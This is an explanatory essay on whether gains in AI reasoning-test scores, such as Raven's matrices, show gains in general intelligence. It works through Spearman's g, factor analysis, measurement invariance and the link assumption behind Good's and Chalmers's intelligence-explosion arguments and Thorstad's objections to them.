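# Whether rising scores on reasoning tests mean rising general intelligence

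## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Many intelligence tests include matrix-reasoning problems, in which a person works out the pattern in a grid of figures and picks the missing piece. AI researchers give their systems similar puzzles. Suppose one system solves 15 of the 36 problems on such a test, and its successor solves 30 a year later. The score has doubled, but the change in general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, is much less clear. It may have doubled too, or grown a little, or the successor may only be better at grid puzzles.

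The answer matters because some arguments about the future of AI use such a score as a surrogate, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. These arguments conclude that AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating pace. Their reasoning depends on the link assumption, which is the claim that gains in the surrogate bring gains in general intelligence.

### A matrix problem and its score

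The best-known matrix test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven published in Britain in 1938. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes a problem like those at the start of the test. A three-by-three grid has its bottom right cell empty, and below it are eight candidate figures. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, and a dark, a striped and a clear line, with one shape and one line in each cell. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanted in the bottom row. The bottom row already has its triangle and diamond, so the missing figure must be a square, and by the other two rules, its line must be dark and slant from upper left to lower right. One candidate fits all three rules. Several others fit only one, and a person who stops looking too early will choose one of those.

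Harder problems keep the same format but have more figures in each cell, more rules, or rules that are more difficult to spot. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule cover almost all the problems in the advanced version of the test. In one, a quantity changes steadily along the row, such as one, two and then three black squares. In another, the figures in the first two cells combine to make the third. The researchers recorded students' eye movements and asked them to describe their thinking aloud. All the students worked through the problems in small repeated steps. The high scorers differed from the rest mainly in that they could infer more abstract rules and keep track of more goals at once. To check whether these differences were enough to explain the scores, the researchers wrote two computer programs. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN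 performed like one of the very best.

The raw score on the test is the number of correct answers. A raw score means little on its own, so test publishers give the test to a large sample of people and record how the raw scores are distributed at each age. An IQ score gives a person's position in the distribution for their age. By convention the average is 100, and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone who scores higher than about 84 percent of their age group has an IQ of 115, and someone who scores higher than about 98 percent has an IQ of 130. IQ is therefore a kind of rank, and it is doubtful whether doubling it means anything.

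Raw scores are harder to interpret for machines than for people. In results from 2,256 British adults that Carpenter and colleagues reproduce, hardly anyone failed the first problems and nearly everyone failed or never reached the last ones. For a person, going from 15 to 30 correct answers therefore usually means solving harder problems, not just more of them. This may not be true for a machine, because later editors of the test chose and ordered the problems by how often people got them wrong, and a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a program. A machine also has no age group to be compared with, so an "IQ" for an AI system only reports where its raw score would fall among human scores.

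### Why scores on different tests go together

Matrices can measure general intelligence only if skill at them reflects more than an isolated knack. The main reason for thinking it does goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he studied 33 boys at a preparatory school. He took their exam rankings in four subjects, adjusted them for age, and obtained a ranking of the boys' musical talent. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Because practice sharpens the ear, he based his main figures for pitch on the 22 boys who took music lessons.

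He then calculated how well each ranking agreed with each of the others. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means that people who do well on one thing tend to do badly on the other. These were his results:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
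| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive. Boys who did well in classics tended to do well in everything else, even in telling two tones apart. A good ear for pitch correlated more strongly with classics than with musical talent. There were many exceptions, and Spearman remarked that the best musician in the school did not rank high intellectually.

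He explained the pattern by proposing that each activity depends on one factor common to all of them and another specific to itself. By his estimate, the common factor accounted for nearly all of the differences between boys in classics and about half of those in music. He provisionally named it "General Intelligence" and wrote that the theory would need much more evidence. His sample was tiny, and when he corrected for measurement error, two of his estimates of the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination came out at 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. Later researchers have repeatedly found positive correlations among mental tests, across very different tests and people. They have not confirmed his stronger claim that a single common factor explains all of these correlations. Tests with similar content, such as two vocabulary tests, usually correlate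 more strongly than one factor would predict.

Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, is a way to find a small number of hypothetical quantities, or factors, that would reproduce a table of correlations if each test depended partly on them. A test's correlation with a factor is its loading on that factor. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests should be roughly the product of their loadings. In Spearman's table, classics has a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65, which predicts a correlation of 0.62 between them. The actual figure is 0.63. For pitch and music, the predicted correlation is 0.43 and the actual one is 0.40. Six loadings therefore summarise the table's fifteen correlations fairly well.

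Psychologists call the factor common to a set of mental tests *g*, and a test's *g*-loading is its correlation with that factor. Tests that require more manipulating of information mentally tend to have higher loadings. Repeating a string of digits backwards, for example, has a higher *g*-loading than repeating it in the order heard. Raven's matrices have a loading of around 0.8, among the highest of any single test.

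*g* and general intelligence have different definitions, though they are easy to confuse. *g* summarises how people differ from one another on a set of tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single ability causes the correlations between test scores or whether they arise in some other way.

### Why matrices became the usual stand-in

Psychologists distinguish fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems by inference, from the knowledge and skill a person has built up through schooling and experience. A vocabulary test mostly measures acquired knowledge, since nobody can infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word without any clues. A matrix problem requires almost no acquired knowledge beyond familiarity with shapes and the idea of a puzzle, because everything else needed for the answer is on the page. "Reasoning ability" here means fluid reasoning.

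Raven had been a student of Spearman, who thought that *g* involved grasping the relations between things, and Raven designed his problems to require this. The test uses no language beyond the instructions, so psychologists could give it to children, old people and patients with whom they wanted to avoid verbal tests. Armies could give it to large numbers of recruits.

Statistical studies later gave researchers another reason to use Raven's matrices. Carpenter and colleagues summarise a study of 241 high-school students in which Marshalek, Lohman and Snow mapped mental tests, placing two tests close together when their scores correlated strongly. The simpler tests fell near the edge, in separate clusters for words, numbers and shapes. The complex reasoning tests, including Raven's, fell in the middle whatever their content. When researchers combined several such maps into an idealised one,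 they put Raven's at the centre. Raven's is therefore a good choice for someone who has time for only one test and wants it to predict scores on the others as well as possible.

Some psychologists went further and called Raven's a pure measure of *g*. Gignac (2015) rejects this claim in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* and describes the earlier research on it as very mixed. For the claim to hold, Gignac says, Raven's scores would have to correlate remarkably strongly with *g* and share nothing beyond *g* with a narrower group of tests, such as other tests of fluid reasoning. Almost nothing in the scores could be specific to Raven's.

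Even an excellent test measures more than the general factor. The square of a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that go with the factor, so a loading of 0.8 means a share of roughly 64 percent. The remaining 36 percent comes from chance, narrower abilities and whatever is specific to matrix problems. When comparing people, this is a modest drawback, and a psychologist can reduce it by adding other tests. It becomes more serious when someone works hard to raise the score on Raven's alone, because the gain may come entirely from the sources of that 36 percent.

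### From a test score to an intelligence explosion

The link assumption matters because of an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers date to 1965 or 1966, imagines a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the repetition behind this explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, a machine more intelligent than people will be better than they are at designing machines, so if people could design it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same holds for each machine after that.

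Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The missed date barely weakens the argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed. The argument depends more basically on an assumption Chalmers states openly, that intelligence exists and that different systems can be compared by how much of it they have. Without this assumption, "more intelligent than itself" has no clear meaning.

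Good's idea is the best-known version of the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows earlier writers in dividing any such hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will cause a break in human history.

In Good's version, the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. The growth has to be very fast and sustained. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Many advocates have faster growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold before eighteen months have passed, and goes to infinity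 at eighteen months. The break in history would come when machines were so much more intelligent than human beings that human beings no longer controlled their own future. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a level at least as far above the most intelligent human being as that person is above a mouse.

Thorstad objects to the claims about growth. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that AI systems might come close to the human level of it. But testing a claim that something will grow a thousandfold requires choosing what to count, and test scores are an obvious candidate. Thorstad mentions one possibility, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. If a score replaces general intelligence in the first part of the hypothesis,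 anyone can check whether the score grows. The link assumption then determines what that growth implies for the other two parts.

The link assumption has two steps. The first is that a higher score means better reasoning ability. In the opening example, this holds if the successor solves 30 problems because it has become better at inference on problems that are new to it, but not if the answers were in its training data or its makers fitted it to the few types of rule that the test uses. BETTERAVEN shows why this step needs evidence. Carpenter and colleagues wrote the program to explain performance on the Raven test, and it scored as well as an outstanding student, but that score is no reason to expect it to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

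The second step is to infer greater general intelligence from better reasoning ability. This requires that a system that gets better at reasoning also gets better at a wide range of other tasks, including designing AI systems if Good's argument is to work. Spearman's correlations are the oldest evidence for this step, but they compare different boys at the same school, whereas the step is about one person, or one line of machines, improving at reasoning. A boy who was better than his classmates at classics had not become better at mathematics by studying Latin. Chalmers offers a strict standard and a looser one for how closely general intelligence has to follow the score.

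## Why does the argument for an intelligence explosion need this link?

Chalmers wrote these standards for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing that people and machines can have more or less of. Some think that there are many ways to assess a thinking system and that none deserves the name "intelligence" more than the rest. Others accept the notion for people but see no reason to extend it to machines. Chalmers replies that the argument for an explosion doesn't need the notion of intelligence if two more specific capacities are related in the right way. That relation is a general form of the link assumption.

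### The argument with two capacities

He calls the first capacity G, which is not the psychologists' *g*. G has to be self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in a system's G brings at least a proportional increase in the G of the systems it can build. The second capacity, H, is one that people care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or bring about peace. Most such capacities do not amplify themselves. Being a skilled peacemaker, for example, does not make a system good at building better peacemakers. H can therefore explode only if it rises along with a self-amplifying G.

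In Good's argument, G and H are both intelligence, so H necessarily rises with G. If they are different abilities, H might not rise with G. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He finds it reasonable to think that people can create systems that program better than they do, that those systems can create even better programmers, and that reasoning will improve along the way.

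To make this exact, Chalmers gives every system a positive number for each capacity, with a higher number for a greater capacity. He then defines two relations:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as the ratio G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G has at least twice the H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that every system above x in G is above y in H. At least one system must really be above x.

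"The score strictly tracks intelligence" means that intelligence keeps up with the score, not the other way around. Chalmers's paraphrase of loose tracking is weaker than his definition. The paraphrase requires only that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. If H were equal to 2 − 1/G, it would meet the paraphrase, because it rises a little whenever G rises, but not the definition, because it never reaches 2.

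The argument's first premise is that G is self-amplifying, starting from human beings. The second is that G loosely tracks H in the systems that descend from human beings. These are the systems that people build, the systems that those systems build, and so on, with G rising each time. Chalmers concludes that there will be systems with far more G and far more H than any human being, unless something stops people or machines from using their ability to build successors. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue could stop them.

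Suppose people have a G of 1 and build a system with a G of 1.1. Because the new system has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, the first premise implies that the best system it can build has at least 1.1 times as much G as the best system they could build. They could build one with 1.1, so it can build one with at least 1.21, which can build one with at least 1.331. In general, if the first step multiplies G by δ, then n generations multiply it by at least δⁿ. With a δ of 1.1, G passes 100 times the human level by the 49th generation, and it eventually passes any level. The second premise extends this result to H, since for any level of H there is a level of G that guarantees it.

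The first premise contains what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In the version about intelligence, this is the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers acknowledges that it could fail if, for example, a 10 percent increase allowed only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then stay below 22 percent, however many generations followed.

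The computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly objected, in a symposium on the paper, that a series of shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered in 2012 that his definitions already fix a minimum size for each step, so a critic has to deny that each system can make the next step, which amounts to denying the proportionality thesis. He called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

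### A test score in the place of G

Suppose G is the score on a reasoning test and H is general intelligence. The second premise is then the loose form of the link assumption. Chalmers notes that the part of his conclusion about G follows from the first premise alone, so a defender who has only that premise can conclude only that machines will get extremely high scores. Machines that solved matrix problems far better than people but were no better at anything else would not bring about a break in human history.

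Chalmers's example uses a reasoning ability as H, which only has to rise along with something else. The substitution puts it in the place of G, where it also has to amplify itself, so a system with a higher score must be able to build systems with proportionately higher scores. A matrix test doesn't involve building systems, so a defender has to assume that systems that are better at the test are also better at designing AI. That assumption is one part of the second step of the link, so the first premise depends on the link too.

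A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley shows how much this assumes. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom existing teachers have taught to surpass them all at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that the proportionality thesis holds here. A teacher who is 10 percent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. Designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects, as Chalmers adds, but a defender of test scores would have to show that it does.

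The argument can avoid the first premise for a time. Scores can rise because human engineers keep improving their systems, and anyone can observe this growth without assuming that the systems improve one another. The argument still needs the second premise, because rising scores show only growth in G.

General intelligence is also hard to use as H, because Chalmers's definitions require a single number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any reduction of general intelligence to one linear quantity is arbitrary. An AI system may be far better than people in some fields and worse in others. If this view is right, there may be no fact about whether a system's general intelligence has doubled. A defender could instead choose several specific capacities, such as doing science or writing software, since Chalmers's argument allows any capacity to be H. But the defender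 would then have to establish a separate link to each capacity.

### Arrival and speed

Suppose the score, G, starts at 1 and doubles with each generation of systems for ten generations. The table shows two ways general intelligence, H, might depend on the score. In one, H equals G. In the other, H equals 1 + log₂ G, so each doubling of the score adds one point to H.

| Generation | Score (G) | General intelligence if H = G | General intelligence if H = 1 + log₂ G |
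|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 |

The same scores correspond to a 1,024-fold increase in general intelligence in one case and an elevenfold increase in the other. Strict tracking holds only when H equals G. In the logarithmic case, strict tracking fails at the second doubling, when the score rises from 2 to 4 but general intelligence rises only from 2 to 3.

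Loose tracking holds in both cases, because it requires only that some score be high enough, however many generations the systems take to reach it. If the level of H to pass is 100 and H equals G, any score above 100 is enough, and the systems get there in the seventh generation. With the logarithm, the score has to exceed 2⁹⁹, a number with thirty digits, and they get there in the hundredth. The logarithmic case may not be far-fetched, since Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

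Chalmers needs only loose tracking to conclude that H will far exceed the human level. The singularity hypothesis also claims that growth will accelerate, which loose tracking cannot support. In the logarithmic case, general intelligence rises by one point per generation, so its growth rate falls from 100% in the first generation to 10% in the tenth.

Growth per year also depends on how long each generation takes. Chalmers considers machines that take two years to design a successor twice as fast as themselves. The next generation takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years, if one ignores the laws of physics. At that pace, even the logarithmic H would pass every level within four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time needed to go once around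 the loop rapidly approaches zero. A reasoning score contains no information about this time. Inferring an explosion on a given timescale from rising scores therefore requires knowing how much general intelligence each gain in the score brings and how quickly the gains follow one another.

### Tests with a maximum score

A score on a test with 36 problems cannot double ten times. A system that starts with one correct answer can double its score five times, to 32, and the system in the opening example that solves 30 problems cannot double its score at all.

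A score that has a maximum also can't loosely track an ability that has none. Suppose one system solves all 36 problems, and let h be its general intelligence. If the score loosely tracked general intelligence, there would be a score x such that at least one system scores above x and every system that scores above x has general intelligence greater than h. Since no system can score above 36, x must be lower than 36. The system that solved all 36 problems therefore scores above x, so its general intelligence would have to be greater than h. But h is its general intelligence, so no such x exists.

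The proof requires that at least one system scores above x. Without this condition, one could set x at 36. Since no system scores above 36, it would then be true that every system scoring above x has whatever level of general intelligence one chose.

A test whose scores could approach the maximum forever without reaching it would avoid the problem. If general intelligence were 1 divided by the share of wrong answers, a system that got 90 percent right would have an intelligence of 10, one that got 99 percent right would have 100, and one that got 99.9 percent right would have 1,000. A test with 36 problems can't do this, because it has no scores between 35 and 36.

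Chalmers has a reply that does not depend on the format of the test. He grants that the proportionality thesis may not hold to infinity, but says it only has to hold for enough generations to get far beyond the human level. In his example, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G doubled each generation, ten generations would be enough. A defender of test scores can likewise say that general intelligence only has to rise with the score up to the level of superintelligence.

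This reply saves the argument from the proof, but it means that every system with a perfect score must be superintelligent. That is not believable for Raven's matrices, because a person who solved every problem would still have only human intelligence. A test with a much wider range might do better, but it would need problems far beyond what any human can solve, and its makers would need some way to know the right answers.

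### Why correlations among people are not enough

The correlations that Spearman and later psychologists found provide much less than the second premise needs. Chalmers's informal description of his argument may suggest otherwise, because he writes there that G and H must be "correlated".

A correlation allows exceptions. Raven's matrices, for example, have a *g*-loading of around 0.8. If matrix scores and *g* are both normally distributed, then in a random pair of people, the one with the better matrix score will have the lower *g* about one time in five. Strict tracking allows no such pairs. Loose tracking allows them at low scores, but it requires every system above some score to have at least the chosen level of general intelligence.

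A correlation also doesn't show whether two quantities grow in proportion. If H equaled 1,000 + G, the correlation would be 1, but a system that doubled its G from 1 to 2 would raise its H by only about 0.1%.

Human data cannot establish loose tracking either, because the claim concerns levels that no human has reached. If general intelligence rose exactly with the score up to the best human score and then stopped rising, every study of people would find a perfect correlation, but a machine that scored a thousand times higher would be no more intelligent than the best human scorer. Chalmers recognises a related difficulty when he writes that measures of intelligence that correlate with certain abilities in humans may not do so in artificial systems, and that it is far from trivial to suppose they will. The human correlations are a reason to look for the link in machines, but they do not show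 that it exists there.

### Correlation obstacles and two fallbacks

Chalmers describes three ways an intelligence explosion could fail to happen. There may be no self-amplifying capacity of interest, or people and machines may not use the capacities they have. The third possibility is that a capacity amplifies itself but few or none of the capacities people care about rise with it, which he calls a "correlation obstacle". For example, programming ability might explode without any comparable gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. The link assumption is that no such obstacle exists between a test score and general intelligence.

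He considers it an open question how far different capacities rise together. Depending on how one measures intelligence, it might correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with wisdom. He suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make any explosion an interesting one, and thinks that a lack of motivation to build successors is more likely to prevent an explosion than weak correlation is. He supports this suspicion mainly with two fallback positions, both of which weaken what the second premise requires.

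One option is to restrict the claim to a single class of systems. G needs to track H only in some type of system, provided that people can build a system of that type and each one can build the next. A defender of test scores could then exclude programs written for the test, such as BETTERAVEN, for instance by limiting the claim to systems that learned from a wide range of material and never practised the test.

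The restriction only helps if we can tell which systems belong to the class without already knowing how intelligent they are. If a defender limits the claim to "systems whose scores reflect their general intelligence", the link holds by definition, but we would have to measure a new system's general intelligence directly to find out whether the link applies to it. The score was supposed to make that unnecessary. Systems can also leave the class, as those in the example above would if their makers started training them for the test.

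The other fallback replaces H with the capacity to create systems that have H. Using happiness as an example, Chalmers finds it not especially plausible that better designers are happier, but somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. If they are, happiness could explode along with design ability, either in the main line of systems or in offshoots, as long as the designers chose to make happy systems. Applied to general intelligence, this means that a high-scoring system with narrow abilities might still design a successor with broad ones.

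A defender who takes this route has to show that high scorers are good at designing generally intelligent systems, rather than that they are generally intelligent themselves. It is hard to see why solving matrix problems would be better evidence of design ability than of general intelligence. A defender could also drop the score and start from the ability to do AI research. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis that Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, takes this approach.

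### Human measures and the example of Turing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2012), in *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, doubts the measures themselves. As Chalmers reports the objection, any measure of intelligence that humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what they want to measure. Raven's matrices are a good example, because their order of difficulty comes from the mistakes people make and may not hold for a machine.

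Chalmers gave two answers in 2012. The first is that a measure centred on human beings will at least capture something they care about, so an explosion in that quantity would still matter enormously. The second is that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure that people did not devise. The first answer is a good one for H, which Chalmers defines as a capacity people care about, but it does not apply to a surrogate. Hardly anyone cares how many matrix problems a machine can solve except as a sign of something else. A distorted score is a worse sign, so the link needs more evidence.

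Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis raises a similar problem. He expects a 10 percent increase in capacities related to intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10 percent. His example is Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computing. Chalmers suggests that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

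Thorstad objects that this example is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement, because it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He also says Chalmers conflates intelligence with design capacity. The thesis is about how intelligence affects the capacity to design, but the example starts from a difference in design capacity. Thorstad thinks that plenty of people in Turing's day surpassed him in intelligence but were far worse at designing intelligent machines. He names none of them, and the comparison would be hard to check. Still, it would be strange to assume that a generation's best computer designer must also have been its most intelligent member.

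Chalmers could avoid shifting between intelligence and design capacity by talking only about design capacity, since his argument does not require G to be intelligence. Thorstad replies that the Turing example would then fail, because it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. His achievements are a reason to think he was far better.

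The example is even less useful if we replace G with a test score. It would then have to show that people with slightly higher scores build machines with much higher scores, but it includes no scores for Turing or his machines.

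## When does a higher score show greater intelligence?

Matrix scores are useful for comparing people whom nobody has coached, but they are a poorer guide once someone has set out to raise them. A simple equation shows why:

score = 0.8*g* + 0.6*s*

Here *g* is the general factor, and *s* is everything specific to the test, from familiarity with its format to luck on the day. Each quantity is standardised to have a population average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. On the IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points. The weight of 0.8 is roughly the *g*-loading of Raven's matrices. If *g* and *s* are unrelated, the other weight is 0.6, because the squares of the two weights must add up to 1.

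### Three ways to get a higher score

Suppose a psychologist tests many people and picks someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115. That person's expected *g* is +0.8 and their expected *s* is +0.6, which together give a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. The +0.8 is an average, and if *g* and *s* are normally distributed, about 9 percent of people with this score have a below-average *g*.

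Suppose a teacher explains the usual rules of matrix problems to one group and raises their *s* by 1. Their scores rise by 0.6, or 9 IQ points, but their *g* does not change. A doctor treats a second group for an illness that had affected all their thinking, and raises their *g* by 0.75. Their scores also rise by 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75).

Nobody could tell the two treatments apart using only the matrix scores. Many mixtures would produce the same scores, such as a rise of 0.3 in *g* with a rise of 0.6 in *s*. Only gains on other tests can distinguish them. The table adds two more tests, with loadings invented for the example.

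| Test | Loading on *g* | Gain after coaching on matrices | Gain after *g* rises by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |

A rise in general intelligence (*g*) raises scores on every test in proportion to the test's *g* loading, while coaching on matrices raises only the matrices score. Telling the two apart therefore requires other tests that no one has coached the test-takers on. These tests must also differ from matrices in content, because the same tricks may work on another puzzle with grids of figures.

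In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that adding tests always leaves more unknowns than scores. Three tests give three scores but involve four unknowns, *g* and three specific parts, and each further test adds one score and one unknown. The gains in the last column could therefore come from three specific gains that happened to have the right sizes. This coincidence is harder to believe when the tests are numerous and unlike one another, so broad gains are strong evidence of a rise in *g*, though not proof.

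### Comparing people and changing a person

We can use a correlation between two tests to predict how one person will compare with others, but not what will happen to a person who changes. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, use the example of a man called John. If John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, we can predict from the correlation that he will probably also do better than most at rotating shapes in his head. But we can't conclude that he used his general intelligence on both tests, because he may have used two different abilities that tend to go together in the population.

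Arthur Jensen, a psychologist and leading defender of *g*, similarly wrote that one could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities and limitations but no *g*, because there would be no other people to differ from.

Brain injuries are a reason to doubt that John uses one ability for everything. Some injuries impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, and others do the reverse. If John relied on a single ability for both verbal and spatial tests, no injury should impair his performance on only one of them. A defender of *g* can answer that such injuries affect narrower abilities and not *g* itself. Kovacs and Conway find this hard to accept, because neuropsychologists have not located a general ability in the brain.

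Likewise, correlations between the scores of different companies' AI systems don't show what changing one of those systems will do.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance when its scores relate to the underlying ability in the same way across different groups or times. Two people with the same *g* then have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The doctor's treatment preserves invariance, because a treated patient scores as well as anyone else with the same *g*. The teacher's coaching breaks it, because a coached person scores 0.6 higher than an uncoached person with the same *g*.

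Coaching changes what a given score indicates about *g*. The coached group's average score is 0.6, but its average *g* is still 0. A coached person who scores +1 is only 0.4 above the group's average, so their expected *g* is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. An uncoached person with the same score has an expected *g* of 0.8.

Since nobody can observe *g* directly, researchers check for invariance by giving each group several tests. They fit a factor model to all the groups at once and require more and more of it to be the same in each:

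1. The same tests depend on the same factors.
2. Each test has the same loading.
3. Each test has the same intercept, which is the score expected of someone whose factors are all zero.

Some researchers also require the specific parts to vary equally in each group. After adding each requirement, researchers check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. The third requirement matters most for interpreting gains, because it means changes in the factors must account for all the differences between the groups' average scores. In the example, a rise of 0.75 in *g* accounts for all three gains in the last column of the table. No rise in *g* can produce gains of 0.6, 0 and 0, so the model would fit the coached group badly until the researchers let the intercept for matrices differ.

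Researchers can check single problems in a similar way, by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. If one group does unexpectedly well on certain problems, those problems probably also measure something else. Researchers could not detect coaching with either method if people were coached on every test in proportion to its loading.

A common shortcut is to check whether scores predict something else, such as school grades, equally well in both groups. Shalizi objects that this is a different question, and cites work by the psychologist Roger Millsap and his co-authors. They showed that if two groups differ in an ability and the test measures it without bias, the predictions should usually differ. For example, the doctor's patients have an average *g* of 0.75 and an average score of 0.6, so a patient who scores +1 has an expected *g* of 0.75 + 0.32, or 1.07. An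 untreated person with the same score has an expected *g* of 0.8. If grades depend on *g*, the patient should get better grades, even though the test measures *g* in the same way in both groups.

Invariance also matters when people report an "IQ" for an AI system. It requires that a machine and a person with the same general intelligence have the same expected score. Training the machine on many matrix problems would be enough to violate this condition.

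### A common cause

Whether improving one ability improves others depends on why they are correlated. Spearman attributed the correlations to a common cause, *g*, a real property of the mind or brain that affects performance on every test. On this view, improving *g* improves every ability, but improving reasoning in another way leaves the other abilities unchanged, because the abilities do not affect *g*. The link assumption would therefore hold only if a higher score came from an improvement in *g*.

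Researchers have not agreed on what causes the general factor. Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck suggested the efficiency with which nerves transmit signals. Kovacs and Conway see some promise in the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, but it accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the general factor. Researchers may still find a single cause, but until they do, nobody can check directly whether a treatment has improved it.

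### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), show that the same correlations can arise without any common cause. They compare the mind to a lake, where clear water, healthy fish and healthy plants tend to occur together. Ecologists can explain this by how the parts of a lake affect one another, without assuming a hidden "lake factor". Mental abilities may also strengthen one another as a child develops, which the researchers call mutualism. For example, a better short-term memory helps the child find better strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently.

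In their model, each ability *x*ᵢ grows according to this equation, where the sum covers all the other abilities:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at *K*ᵢ, a limit set by resources such as the size of the relevant neural system. The second term adds the growth due to other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* strengthens ability *i*. The constant *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth.

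The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and drew the limits independently, so that a high limit for one ability did not predict high limits for the others. The abilities were uncorrelated when every *M* was zero, but when every *M* was 0.05, the correlations were around 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The researchers got almost the same results when they removed the mutual help and made the limits correlated, which imitates a common cause, so factor analysis cannot distinguish these two simulations.

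Raising one ability would distinguish the mutualist model from the simulation with correlated limits. In the mutualist model, growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the boost it gets from the others, or *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. With 16 abilities and every *M* at 0.05, a lasting rise of one standard deviation in one ability therefore raises each of the others by a sixth of a standard deviation. In the simulation with correlated limits, raising the limit of one ability does not affect the others.

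Even under mutualism, training one ability would improve the others by much less than the correlation between them suggests. Someone one standard deviation above average in one ability is, on average, half a standard deviation above average in each of the others, but using this figure to predict the effect of training would overestimate it threefold. A gain also has to last to show greater intelligence. In this model, the levels at which abilities settle don't depend on where they started, so a boost would fade if it didn't change the limits on each ability or how much each improves the others.

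A high *g*-loading doesn't show which ability is worth improving. Van der Maas and colleagues ran one simulation in which a single ability strongly influenced all the others, and another in which all the others strongly influenced it. That ability had the highest loading both times. The high loading of Raven's matrices could likewise mean that reasoning supports many abilities or that it depends on many. Improving reasoning would do far more good in the first case.

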